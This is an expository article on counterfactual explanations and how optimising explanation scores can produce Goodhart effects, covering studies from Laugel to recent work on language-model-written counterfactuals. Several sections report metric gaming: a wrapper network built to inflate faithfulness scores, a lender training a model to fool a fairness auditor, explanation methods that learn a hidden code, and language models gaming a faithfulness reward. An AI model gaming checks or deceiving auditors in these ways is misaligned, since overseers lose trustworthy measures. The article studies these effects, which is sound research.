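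To look for such pockets, Laugel and colleagues drew a sphere around each person or object in the test data. Each sphere extended to the nearest correctly classified training example of the other class. They filled it with random points, kept those the model assigned to the other class, and linked neighbouring points into chains. If a chain did not reach a training example, they widened the search in layers until the chain reached one or stopped growing.

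In tests on two small datasets, Boston house prices and records of reoffending, between 29% and 81% of cases had at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby. The figure was highest for the reoffending records, where an average of 27% of the counterfactuals near each case were unjustified. On the house prices, 63% of cases had an unjustified counterfactual nearby when the model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, compared with 29% for a support vector machine, which draws a smoother boundary. Logistic regression produces no unjustified counterfactuals, because its boundary is a single flat surface.

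These percentages describe the risk around a case, not how often an explanation goes wrong. Laugel and colleagues measured that separately by running three published methods on the most exposed cases, where at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. Even there, the methods avoided most of the pockets. Between 63% and 100% of the counterfactuals they produced were justified, and at least 94% were for the reoffending records.

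Laugel and colleagues suggest that a method can find counterfactuals better connected to the data by accepting a greater distance. A method that maximised the model's confidence within a distance limit did slightly better than one that minimised distance. The gap was 16 percentage points on one artificial dataset and no more than two on the others. This fits a Goodhart effect, but the two methods also differ in other ways, and connection to the data is itself a computed property. Adversarial examples appeared to pass the connection test in the team's preliminary experiments.

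### Pulling the search towards the training data

Since 2019, many developers have tried to solve these problems by adding a term for computational plausibility. One such term uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an input into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on real applications rebuilds similar ones accurately and strange ones badly, so the size of its error indicates how strange an input is. Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, write the term as

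$$L_{AE}=\gamma\,\lVert x'-AE(x')\rVert^{2}$$

where $AE(x')$ is the rebuilt version of the counterfactual and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the term.

This term has a weakness, because it takes no account of class. In one of their examples, the search turned a 5 into something that the classifier labelled as a 3. The image still looked like a 5, and the autoencoder rebuilt it as a 5. Van Looveren and Klaise therefore added a second term:

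$$L_{proto}=\theta\,\lVert ENC(x')-proto_j\rVert^{2}$$

$ENC(x')$ is the compressed form of the counterfactual. The prototype $proto_j$ is the average compressed form of several training examples that the model assigns to the new class $j$, chosen because they are close to the original. The term pulls the search towards a typical member of that class, and $\theta$ sets the strength of this pull.

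They tested six combinations of terms on handwritten digits, with 1,500 counterfactuals for each. Their main score, IM1, divides the error of an autoencoder trained only on the new class by the error of one trained only on the old class, so a lower value means a closer resemblance to the new class. The average IM1 was 1.56 with neither term, 1.36 with the autoencoder term and 1.16 with the prototype term alone. The prototype term also cut the average search time from 13 seconds to 3, but the changes became larger and less sparse.

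Some of this loss of sparsity was probably worthwhile. A dataset on breast tumours records each characteristic of the cell nuclei as a mean, an error and a worst value. If the worst radius increases, the mean radius usually should too. The search with prototypes tended to change such values together, which is more coherent, but the sparsity score counts each one as a separate change.

Van Looveren and Klaise call their counterfactuals more interpretable, but they define interpretable as close to the training data of the new class, and only the researchers judged the images. IM1 can also mislead because it is a ratio. An input that resembles neither class, with errors of 10 and 20, would score 0.5. An input that resembles both, with errors of 1 and 1, would score 1, which is worse. A search that minimised IM1 could therefore move away from the data altogether.

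### Searching inside a generative model

Another repair restricts what the search can produce. Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, introduced Revise, which uses a generative model: a network that has learned to turn short codes into realistic records. Revise converts the applicant's record into a code $z$, then adjusts the code in small steps until the decision flips. It minimises

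$$\ell\bigl(f(G(z)),1\bigr)+\lambda\,c\bigl(x,G(z)\bigr)$$

Here $G(z)$ is the record that the generative model produces from the code $z$, $\ell$ penalises any output other than approval, and $c$ is the distance from the original record. Every candidate comes from the generative model, so it should resemble a real client's record.

One of the published examples shows that this does not always work. A neural network had predicted that a client would default on a credit card. Revise recommended a record that no client could have, in which the highest bill of the past six months was 1,549 but the most recent bill was 2,060. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge the contradiction and suggest that constraints on the original features would fix it. The recommendation also reduced the number of months overdue from 12 to 0.4 and the latest payment from 80 to zero. An earlier method that favoured few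 changes recommended that the same client raise the latest payment from 80 to 6,010 and change marital status. Joshi and colleagues reasonably call such large jumps unrealistic, but neither recommendation would have helped the client much.

The method does worse on sparsity and on coverage, the share of cases for which it finds a counterfactual. Delaney and colleagues point out that a small step in the code can alter many features at once, and they cite a failure rate of 22% on handwritten digits. They later compared the method's counterfactuals with ones that people had made.

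Using a generative model does not separate explanations from attacks either. Security researchers use such models to make "natural" adversarial examples, which look like ordinary data but which the classifier gets wrong. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that one of these attacks has the same objective as C-CHVAE, a counterfactual method that looks for the smallest change in the latent code, provided that both use the same generative model and may change every feature. On the census and defendant records, with a neural network as the classifier, the two methods' rankings of the changes had correlations of 0.98 and 1.00.

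### Starting from real people

NICE, the algorithm that copies values from a real case into the application, avoids some of these problems. It always finds a counterfactual, because copying every value produces the real case itself. In the comparison by Brughmans and colleagues, the prototype method of Van Looveren and Klaise found a counterfactual for 77% of cases when the model was a neural network and 68% when it was a random forest.

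The same comparison shows what happens as the search moves away from the real case. Brughmans and colleagues ranked the ten algorithms on each score, with 1 as the best rank, and averaged the ranks across datasets. They also checked whether each counterfactual still worked on a second model trained on the same data. These are the results for three versions of NICE, with counterfactuals made for a neural network and the random forest as the second model:

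| Version | Proximity rank | Autoencoder error rank | Rank on distance to five nearest neighbours | Valid for second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real case, unaltered | 5.10 | 3.10 | 1.92 | 94.3% |
| Optimised for plausibility | 3.48 | 3.27 | 2.76 | 81.3% |
| Optimised for proximity | 1.72 | 4.15 | 3.92 | 68.7% |

The last column matters most to an applicant. If the bank replaced its model while she was working towards a higher income, the closest counterfactual would have stopped working in almost a third of cases. All three versions start from the same real case and explain the same model, so the difference comes from what the search optimises. This is better evidence of harm from optimising proximity than a comparison of unrelated algorithms, although whether a counterfactual still works under a second model is only one part of its value to users.

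The plausibility version shows a similar pattern. It minimises autoencoder error and roughly matches the unaltered real cases on that score, but it does significantly worse than they do on every other plausibility score, including IM1. This is partly because real cases belong to the data by definition, which gives them an advantage on any measure of closeness to the data. But the result also shows that success on one plausibility score does not guarantee success on the others. Across all ten algorithms, the correlations between different plausibility scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.75, while those between different distance formulas were all above 0.9.

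A more plausible counterfactual can also be less helpful. In one example, the model predicts that a 52-year-old saleswoman who works 60 hours a week earns less than $50,000 a year. The proximity version changes only her capital gains, to $5,178. The plausibility version also changes her age to 54, presumably because people with capital gains tend to be older. The real case makes both changes and reduces her working week to 50 hours. The change in capital gains was enough to flip the output, so the other changes give her no information about what the decision depended on.

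Freiesleben defends closeness by arguing that if an explanation includes a change of gender that had no effect on the output, the applicant will wrongly conclude that gender was a cause. This is a good argument against superfluous changes, but not for choosing the closest counterfactual. In the loan example, getting a degree might flip the decision, and so might combining a slightly higher income with a smaller loan. If neither part of that combination is enough alone, neither explanation includes a superfluous change, so the argument gives no reason to prefer the closer one.

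### When a flipped output is not an improvement

Developers have also made it faster to generate counterfactuals that score well on the usual metrics. In *CounterNet*, Guo, Nguyen and Yadav (2021) train a predictive model together with a network that generates its counterfactuals. Training minimises the model's prediction error, a penalty for counterfactuals that fail to flip the output, and the squared distance between each counterfactual and its original. They report validity above 98% and a shorter L1 distance than competing methods. They call this distance the "cost of change" and state that it and validity determine a counterfactual's quality. Their results show that the network learned what it was trained to do and that it generates counterfactuals much faster than methods that solve a new problem for each applicant.

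Even a validity of 100% would be weak evidence that applicants end up better off, because validity is a proxy too. The counterfactual for the woman with the invented pets is valid, but it makes her no more likely to repay her loan. The shortcuts in König and colleagues' simulations had the same flaw.

Genuine changes can also leave people worse off if they are only just large enough to change the decision. Suppose a bank approves everyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying, and its model estimates these chances accurately. On average, its borrowers repay 92% of the time. The nearest counterfactual takes a rejected applicant exactly to the 80% threshold, so 20% of the people who follow such advice would default, compared with 8% of the bank's existing borrowers. A default could harm them more than the rejection did. Advice with a wider margin would lower this risk but score worse on proximity.

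Validity is also a weaker guarantee than it may seem, because it holds only if everything else about the person stays the same. An applicant who raises her income as advised may meanwhile have moved house or changed jobs. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) consider a stronger guarantee, that the recommended values would change the decision whatever the person's other features were. They prove that no method can give this guarantee and also always provide an explanation that includes only changed values. Some of the conflict between desirable properties is therefore logical, and a better search algorithm could not remove it. They also identify five families of counterfactual explanation and place nearly all existing methods in one of them.

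### Choosing among conflicting scores

Because so many scores conflict, some researchers have stopped looking for a single best one. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, notes that there are no clear guidelines for using individual measures of counterfactuals, beyond checking validity. Even very similar methods can recommend quite different changes.

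Stefanowski and two colleagues proposed collecting counterfactuals from several methods and then narrowing them down. They first discard any candidate if another is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The remaining candidates form the Pareto front. If the front is small, the user can look through it. Otherwise, the procedure selects the candidate closest to a hypothetical ideal that has the best value found for each score.

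The loan example shows how this works. Suppose that the methods produce three valid options, with lower numbers better on every score:

| Option | Proximity | Sparsity | Distance to approved applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one more level of education | 0.25 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B: income up $4,000, loan down $5,000 | 0.29 | 2 | 0.2 |
| C: income up $10,000, loan down $6,000, one more year in the job | 0.45 | 3 | 0.3 |

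Option B is better than C on all three scores, so the procedure discards C. A and B form the Pareto front, and the ideal candidate would score 0.25, 1 and 0.2. If each score is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the front, A is 1 away from the ideal on one score, and B is 1 away on two. Their straight-line distances from the ideal are 1 and 1.41, so the procedure selects A, the degree.

A wins because proximity and sparsity measure much the same thing. Their correlations were between 0.76 and 0.85 across the algorithms that Brughmans and colleagues compared. Including both counts small changes twice and plausibility only once, and without sparsity the two options would tie. Stefanowski considers it an advantage that the ideal-point step needs no information about the user's preferences, but the result then depends on how the scores are chosen and scaled instead. None of the three scores measures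 the effort of earning a degree.

The Pareto front also offers limited protection against adversarial examples. If one candidate is closer to the original than all the others, none of them can dominate it, however meaningless the change. The ideal-point step may still reject it if it scores poorly on another metric. Showing the applicant the whole front would be a better safeguard, since she knows whether she can go back to college. Stefanowski reports that the selected counterfactuals were competitive with those of the best single methods on several datasets, but that comparison does not measure whether applicants make better choices with a Pareto front than with a single recommendation.

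None of these analyses involved applicants. They can still reveal faults that don't depend on the reader, such as a bill history that contradicts itself or advice that fails under the bank's next model. But they cannot establish whether the saleswoman would learn more from one change or from three, or whether a counterfactual that resembles the training data also seems realistic to her. To find that out, researchers have to ask people or watch how they use the explanations.

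## Experiments that raise explanation scores directly

Some researchers have deliberately raised an explanation score and observed what else changed. If a trick raises the score without changing the explanations, the score can be gamed. To show a Goodhart effect in ordinary research, an experiment would have to optimise the score without such a trick and still produce explanations that help people no more than lower-scoring ones do, or help them less.

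The two most direct experiments concern feature attributions for text classifiers, not counterfactuals. They are still relevant because the scores they test, like validity, depend on the model's output for an altered input.

### Raising the score without changing the explanation

A feature attribution for a film review marks the words that most influenced the classifier. To check the choice of words, researchers delete part of the review and run the classifier again. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, studied two popular scores of this kind:

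$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(\hat y\mid x)-f(\hat y\mid x\setminus\hat e)$$

$$\text{sufficiency}=f(\hat y\mid \hat e)-f(\hat y\mid x)$$

Here $f(\hat y\mid x)$ is the classifier's confidence in its predicted label $\hat y$ for the whole review $x$, $\hat e$ is the set of marked words, and $x\setminus\hat e$ is the review without them. Comprehensiveness is high if confidence drops sharply when the marked words are removed. Sufficiency is high if confidence stays high when the classifier sees only the marked words. If the classifier is 70% confident that a review is positive, and 40% confident without the marked words, comprehensiveness is 0.3. The two scores cannot add up to more than 1.

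Both scores can be manipulated because they rely on fragments that do not look like whole reviews: the review without its marked words, and the marked words alone. Hsia and colleagues trained a second network to tell whole reviews from the two kinds of fragment, and wrapped it around the classifier. The wrapper passed whole reviews to the original classifier, so the predictions and the marked words stayed the same. It returned full confidence in the label for the marked words alone and zero confidence for the leftovers. In the example, this would raise comprehensiveness from 0.3 to 0.7.

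On film reviews, the wrapper raised comprehensiveness by an average of 0.59 and sufficiency by 0.05. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the gains were 0.63 and 0.20. The classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, did not change on either dataset but fell by up to 1.5 points on two others. The table shows the sum of the two explanation scores on film reviews for three standard attribution methods and for words marked at random.

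| Method | Without wrapper | With wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Random words | −0.05 | 0.77 |

Random words scored lowest without the wrapper, but with it they scored twice as high as the best unwrapped method and slightly higher than wrapped integrated gradients. The scores were then almost useless for distinguishing an explanation from a random selection.

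This is causal Goodhart, like the teacher who alters the grades. It is also plainly gaming, since nobody who wanted better explanations would build such a wrapper. So the result doesn't show what happens when developers simply search for explanations that score well. Hsia and colleagues reply that benchmarks exist to be optimised, so scores on a good benchmark should rise only when the technology improves.

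Hsia and colleagues also gamed EVAL-X, a score designed to detect explanations that merely encode the answer. It measures how well an independent model can predict the correct label from the marked words alone. The researchers marked the words most typical of the predicted label in the training data, ignoring how the classifier had reached its decision. With 100 marked words, the independent model was right 92.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the classifier.

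A wrapper could change which counterfactuals exist, though not the proximity or sparsity of a given one, because those are calculated only from the original and changed values. If a bank made its model approve any application with an income ending in half a cent, its decisions would stay the same, because no real application would list such an income. But a thorough enough search would then find a valid counterfactual for every rejected applicant, with one changed feature and a distance of almost zero.

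### Searching for the best-scoring explanation

In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) asked why researchers, if they trust the scores used to evaluate feature attributions, don't simply search for the explanation that scores highest. Minimal-edit methods already do the equivalent for counterfactuals when they minimise distance.

Zhou and Shah worked with a classifier of sentences from film reviews, and each explanation ranked a sentence's words by importance. They used versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency that average the results of removing or adding words one at a time in that order, and combined the two into a single target. A sentence of 19 words, the average length, has about $1.2\times10^{17}$ possible rankings, far too many to check.

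They used a beam search instead. It starts by trying each word as the most important, then repeatedly extends each partial ranking with every possible next word, keeping only the 100 best partial rankings after each step. This works because the target is a sum with one term for each number of words removed or added, so an unfinished ranking already has a partial score.

The search reached 0.720 on the target. The best existing method was LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one input, and it reached 0.649. To find out whether the search had merely exploited the formula, Zhou and Shah compared the methods on four other scores:

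| Method | Target | Removing top word flips decision | Share of words removed before flip (lower is better) | Deletion correlation | Insertion correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.720 | 25.0% | 25.2% | 0.438 | 0.423 |
| LIME | 0.649 | 25.5% | 28.1% | 0.527 | 0.342 |
| Occlusion | 0.469 | 26.4% | 40.6% | 1.000 | 0.396 |
| Random | 0.006 | 3.4% | 72.3% | 0.004 | 0.599 |

Occlusion rates each word by how much the model's confidence drops when only that word is removed. Deletion correlation compares the ratings with those same drops, so occlusion gets a perfect score by construction. Of these scores, the share of words removed before the decision flips is the most similar to the sparsity of a counterfactual, and the beam search did best on it.

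Random rankings scored highest on insertion correlation, which was a poor proxy for explanation quality from the start. The metric is computed by adding words to an empty sentence, from least to most important, and it is higher when the model's confidence rises steadily. By convention, words that count against the prediction rank as least important, such as "boring" in a mostly positive review. A good explanation's ranking therefore puts those words first, and confidence dips before it rises. A random order mixes both kinds of word, so confidence rises more steadily.

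Excluding that score, the beam search beat LIME on one of the three remaining scores, fell just short on another and did clearly worse on the third. Its advantage on the target therefore only partly carried over to the other scores, as one would expect from regressional Goodhart, but nothing suggests that the search made explanations worse overall.

Zhou and Shah also checked whether the search had exploited quirks of the classifier. They added noise to the rankings, expecting scores that depended on quirks to collapse. The beam search declined slightly faster than other methods on some scores but generally stayed competitive. They then randomised the labels of the training sentences and planted telltale words, so that a classifier could succeed only by relying on those words. When they added a single word, such as "terrible" or "excellent", the beam search found it every time. When they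 planted whole sentences or replaced common words, no method was consistently best. Planting words is a stronger test than the held-out scores because the search isn't given the planted words.

Zhou and Shah conclude that these results "largely dispel" the Goodhart objection. The results are evidence against a severe failure within this family of scores, but the held-out scores were also automated, and all the scores rest on the assumption that changing an important word should change the output. An explanation could do well on every one and still mislead a reader. They call for tests of "demonstrable utility", such as whether an explanation helps people notice that a model relies on something irrelevant. Increasing the number of rankings kept by the search from 1 to 100 raised the target score from 0.697 to 0.720, but Zhou and Shah reported the held-out scores only for 100. The experiment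 therefore cannot show whether stronger optimisation weakened the link between the target and held-out scores.

In newer work, too, gains on one score do not reliably carry over to others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained language models to write reasoning that scored higher on one measure of faithfulness, meaning how well the reasoning reflects what the model does. Scores on closely related measures rose in only 45 of 72 cases on one dataset and 51 of 72 on another. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes how such measures differ in the comparisons they make, how they assess each comparison and how they combine the results. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) tracks the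 length of explanations and their overlap with the prompt to detect models that game their reward.

A clearer Goodhart effect appeared when researchers optimised explanations to help a second model, the student, predict the classifier's output. Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022) recount in *Learning to Scaffold* that explanation methods trained this way sometimes learned a code. They marked only punctuation or very common words, and the student inferred the classifier's output from which ones were marked. These explanations would have been useless to a person.

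Fernandes and colleagues closed this loophole by showing the student explanations only during training, then having it predict the classifier's outputs for new inputs without them. The optimisation could only reweight the classifier's attention heads, the components that determine how much each word draws on the others. With 500 training reviews, students trained with explanations matched the classifier's output 91.5% of the time, compared with 81.7% for students trained without them.

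The optimised explanations also agreed better with words that people had marked in film reviews, scoring 0.73 against 0.68 for unoptimised attention (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Three volunteers preferred them for images, but on a translation task they were no better overall than the best existing method. Three volunteers is a very small sample, and they judged which explanation came closest to their own reasoning, not which one helped them understand the model. Still, this is some evidence that optimising an automated score can improve explanations by a human standard.

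### Making recourse look fair

A lender can also raise a score by changing its model. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues imagine an auditor who checks whether rejected women and rejected men face equally distant counterfactuals:

$$\Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{women}}\bigl[d(x,A(x))\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{men}}\bigl[d(x,A(x))\bigr]\Bigr|\le\tau$$

$A(x)$ is the counterfactual that the search finds for applicant $x$, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a group, and $\tau$ is the largest gap the auditor will accept.

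The manipulation works because searches such as Wachter and colleagues' method and DiCE can get stuck in different places depending on where they start. The lender first trains the model together with a small fixed change, $\delta$, that pushes rejected men towards approval when added to their records. It then holds $\delta$ fixed and keeps training the model so that searches from the real records end equally far away for both groups, while searches from the men's records plus $\delta$ end much closer. In one illustration, $\delta$ changes a man's age by half a year. The auditor sees equal treatment, but the lender can add $\delta$ whenever it wants to offer a man an easier route to approval.

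Slack and colleagues tested this on a model that predicts violent crime in American communities. With Wachter and colleagues' method, the average distance was 35.68 for majority-Black communities and 35.31 for the others. Adding $\delta$ cut the figure for the others to 1.76, a twentyfold reduction. With three other search methods the reduction was 2.3- to 4.5-fold, and on German credit records it was roughly twofold. Accuracy fell by at most 3.3 percentage points. But $\delta$ was not always tiny, totalling 0.80 standard deviations across 99 features in the twentyfold case and 2.5 across seven features in one of the credit models.

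This is adversarial Goodhart, not evidence that searching harder for short distances harms users. The researchers measured both distances from the original record, so the closer counterfactual already existed and the ordinary search missed it. Better searches made the manipulation less effective. The reduction in distance was 4.3 times for a search from a random starting point, but 1.2 times for one that added noise to the original record. In the second case, the manipulated model's accuracy also dropped to 75.3%. An auditor could also use fewer features or require a simpler model, though much smaller models were less accurate.

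### Training models to have more plausible counterfactuals

Altering a model can also be an honest attempt to improve its explanations. Revise and similar methods make counterfactuals more plausible by searching inside a separate generative model, but the results may reflect that model more than the classifier. In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) tested Revise on Californian housing data, with an ordinary group of neural networks as the classifier. Compared with Wachter and colleagues' method, Revise roughly halved implausibility, from 1.13 to 0.58, but barely reduced unfaithfulness, from 4.04 to 3.96. Unfaithfulness here is a counterfactual's average distance from inputs that the classifier itself treats as typical of the new class. Revise improved both scores when the classifiers had also learned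 to model the data.

Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, therefore change the classifier. During training, they repeatedly generate counterfactuals for the current model and add a penalty:

$$\text{div}=M_\theta(x')-M_\theta(x^{+})$$

$M_\theta$ is the model's raw score for the desired class, $x'$ is a counterfactual, and $x^{+}$ is a real member of that class, such as an applicant who repaid a loan. Reducing the penalty lowers the score for the counterfactual and raises it for the real applicant. Counterfactuals that look nothing like real borrowers then tend to stop flipping the decision, so the search has to move closer to real borrowers. Another term reuses unfinished counterfactuals as adversarial examples. If the search has changed every feature only slightly, the model is trained to keep the original label.

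The experiments used two measures of implausibility: the average distance from a counterfactual to real members of the desired class, and the difference between the distributions of counterfactuals and real members. The table compares the new training with conventional training.

| Dataset | Reduction in average distance | Reduction in distribution difference | Validity, conventional → new |
|---|---|---|---|
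| Concentric circles (artificial) | 58.9% | 93.8% | 51% → 100% |
| Census income | 0.2% (not significant) | 34.4% | 99% → 68% |
| Californian housing | 10.7% | 63.1% | 100% → 100% |
| Credit card default | 10.1% | 50.4% | 100% → 72% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10.7% | 24.8% | 100% → 94% |
| Average of all nine datasets | 15.6% | 25.3% | 94% → 91% |

The headline reduction of "up to 90%" comes from the artificial circles data. The reductions also cover only valid counterfactuals, and on the census data the search failed in almost a third of cases after the new training. If the hardest cases drop out, the average can improve without anyone receiving a better explanation. Altmeyer and colleagues reply that a longer search would find more counterfactuals, and that a valid one is of little use if it demands too much of the person.

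There are good reasons to think the training improves the model as well as the score. The new models were much more accurate on inputs altered by an attacker, and about as accurate on ordinary data except on the Give Me Some Credit dataset. The method can also make a model rely less on features that people cannot change. On the credit card data, it eliminated the model's measured sensitivity to age. The counterfactuals come from the new model, so they describe real changes in how it decides.

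However, the training pulls counterfactuals towards real examples, and both scores reward this. The researchers also used the average distance to tune the method. That measure is flawed because the point with the shortest average distance to the outer of two concentric circles is their shared centre, where there are no data. The distribution measure does not have this flaw and also improved on most datasets, so the flaw is unlikely to explain the whole result.

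The experiment did not measure user value, so it shows neither gaming nor a Goodhart effect. Altmeyer and colleagues call the explanations "meaningful to recipients", but they did not test them on any recipients. More plausible counterfactuals also did not consistently make recourse easier, as measured by the usual metric, distance. When every feature was free to change, the average distance rose by 22% to 41% on four datasets and fell by 12% to 40% on four others. A loan applicant might lose an easy route to approval because a meaningless change, such as claiming two more pets, no longer improves her chances. The bank's decisions would be more sensible, but she would have to do more to get the loan.

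## Tests of counterfactuals written by language models

A language model can classify an input and then write a counterfactual for its own answer. A bank employee might give a chatbot a rejected loan application, ask whether the applicant would repay, and then ask what changes to the application would reverse its answer. Unlike a minimal-edit method, the chatbot does not test candidate edits as it goes, so it might give the same answer to the application it wrote.

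To test a counterfactual written by a language model, researchers record the model's answer to an input, ask the model to revise the input so that the answer would change, and submit the revision in a new conversation, where the first answer cannot influence the second. The revision is valid if the answer changes. Minimality, or how close the revision comes to the smallest change that would flip the answer, is harder to check. There are too many ways to rewrite a paragraph for anyone to find the smallest change that works, so most studies of text only measure how similar the revision is to the original.

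### Large edits that work and small edits that fail

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using small tables that contained every possible input. In one task, a model predicted from age and education whether a person earned more than $50,000. The table had 1,920 rows, one for each combination of 80 ages and 24 levels of education. The other tasks were to predict house prices and heart disease from four features each. The team collected a model's answer for every row, so for any row they could find the nearest one with the opposite answer.

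They measured distance with a version of the proximity score that divides by the number of features, so it runs from 0 to 1. The excess distance of a valid revision $x'$ is

$$d(x,x')-d(x,x^{*})$$

where $x$ is the original and $x^{*}$ is the nearest input that flips the answer. A revision is an exact match if it flips the answer and no closer input would.

The team tested seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, with two prompts. In the first, the team asked only for a revision that would change the answer. In the second, it asked for the smallest such revision and explained how to calculate the distance. The table shows averages across the models.

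| Task | Request | Validity | Excess distance | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Any change | 97% | 0.13 | 9% |
| Income | Smallest change | 36% | 0.02 | 18% |
| House price | Any change | 96% | 0.36 | under 0.1% |
| House price | Smallest change | 20% | 0.03 | 12% |
| Heart disease | Any change | 98% | 0.36 | under 0.1% |
| Heart disease | Smallest change | 27% | 0.02 | 14% |

On the income task, asking for the smallest change cut mean validity from 97.14% to 36.30%. Across all models and tasks, this request produced an exact match 14.9% of the time. The results were similar with other distance formulas and with twenty rewordings of each prompt, although the team ran those checks on only one model.

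The large edits were valid because they were extreme. When o3 had to revise a house so that it would predict a price above $1.5 million, 46% of the time it returned the biggest house in the table, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. Owners of very different cheaper houses would therefore get the same explanation. They could not learn from it whether another 1,000 square feet would be enough, or whether the number of bathrooms matters. A margin beyond the threshold can be useful, for example to a borrower who might otherwise default, but these edits do not show where the threshold is.

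The small edits usually stopped short of the threshold. They succeeded mainly when the original was already close to it, which helps to explain the very low excess distances, since the average leaves out failed edits. A failed edit is worse than one that overshoots, because it is a false statement about the model, and an applicant who followed it would be rejected again.

Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of these failures. Most likely, the models could not predict their own answers. In 30 samples of written reasoning, a DeepSeek model never tried to work out what it would answer, and it often referred to the decision boundary as if it belonged to another model. Instructing it to predict its answer for at least five candidates raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Unstable answers could not explain most of the failures. When the team reworded the income question in 50 ways for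 Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its invalid edits stayed invalid under every wording. Arithmetic was not the obstacle for the best models either, since o3 picked the closest of four houses in all 1,000 trials of a test.

Validity and minimality do not conflict in principle, although Mayne and colleagues describe their results as a trade-off between the two. The nearest row with the opposite answer is both valid and minimal, and a program could find it by checking all 1,920 rows. The models had to answer without this check. No search optimised a score, so the drop in validity is a failure to carry out the request rather than a Goodhart effect.

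All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the 36% is not an estimate of current performance. The later studies of edits described below also used small or older models.

### Training a model on the scores

One response is to train the model to write edits that score well. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MACRO*, did this with four models of 4 to 12 billion parameters in seven languages. The models sorted short texts by topic and Bible verses by theme. For each text, the model first wrote several candidate counterfactuals, and a program scored each one:

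$$R=w_1R_{\text{flip}}+w_2R_{\text{margin}}+w_3R_{\text{edit}}$$

$R_{\text{flip}}$ is 1 if the candidate gets the desired label and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{margin}}$ is higher if the flip is decisive or, when the flip fails, if the model's confidence in the old label fell. $R_{\text{edit}}$ is 1 minus the ratio of single-character changes to the length of the original. The weights $w$ set the importance of each part.

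The team formed a preference pair from the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring candidates. If the model had just copied the original text, the copy became the rejected text in the pair. The team dropped texts for which no candidate flipped the label. They then trained the model with direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred text more likely relative to the rejected one while keeping the model close to its starting state.

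An invented example with equal weights shows why the score needs all its parts:

| Candidate | Flip | Margin | Edit | Total | Total without flip | Total without edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes a few words, flips the label | 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 1.80 |
| Rewrites nearly everything, flips the label | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.90 |
| Changes one word, does not flip the label | 0 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 1.53 | 1.53 | 0.55 |

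The first candidate wins on the full score. The near-copy wins if the flip score is removed, and the complete rewrite wins if the edit score is removed. The results were similar when the team retrained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, without parts of the score. Without the flip score, validity fell by almost 12 percentage points and the edits became smaller. Without the edit score, validity rose, but the edited texts were much further from the originals. Leaving either score out of training can therefore improve the other while making the omitted one worse.

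Training with the full score produced average relative gains of 12.55% in validity and 3.13% in minimality over prompting the same models without the training. Averaged over the models and datasets, validity rose from about 62.5% to 69%, and similarity to the original rose from about 0.65 to 0.67 on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. The team concludes that the training largely mitigates the trade-off that Mayne and colleagues found. The training did improve both scores at once, but the smallest edit that would work is unknown for free text, so the results do not show how much further the edits could shrink.

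Validity rose, as expected, because the training rewarded nearly the same quantity. Fluency is a better test because the training score did not measure it, and it improved by 18.63%. The trained models also copied the original text 58% less often and wrote in the wrong language about half as often. A Swahili speaker who gets back her own sentence, or a revision in English, has no usable explanation, so reducing these errors must have some value to readers.

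Beyond that, the study doesn't show that readers benefited. When the team added the counterfactuals to a classifier's training data, accuracy rose from 92.5% to 93.1% on one dataset and from 76.9% to 77.2% on the other, which benefits developers. The team lists "No Human Evaluation" as a limitation and attributes it to cost and the difficulty of recruiting native speakers of some languages.

### Letting the writer check its work

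A simpler remedy is to test each edit and let the language model try again if it fails. *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) presents a version called iFlip, in which the language model explains a separate, smaller classifier. If an edit does not flip the classifier's label, the language model revises it using feedback, which may be the classifier's confidence, a list of influential words, or the language model's own written criticism. The process stops when the label flips or after a fixed number of attempts.

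Compared with three existing methods, iFlip improved validity by 78.8% in relative terms, while similarity to the original fell by 4.95%. Much of the benefit seems to come from checking and retrying, whatever the feedback contains. On news articles, the smallest language model reached 74.2% validity when told only that its edit had failed, and 73.5% when given written criticism. Stopping at the first success also helped, because further revisions sometimes undid successful edits.

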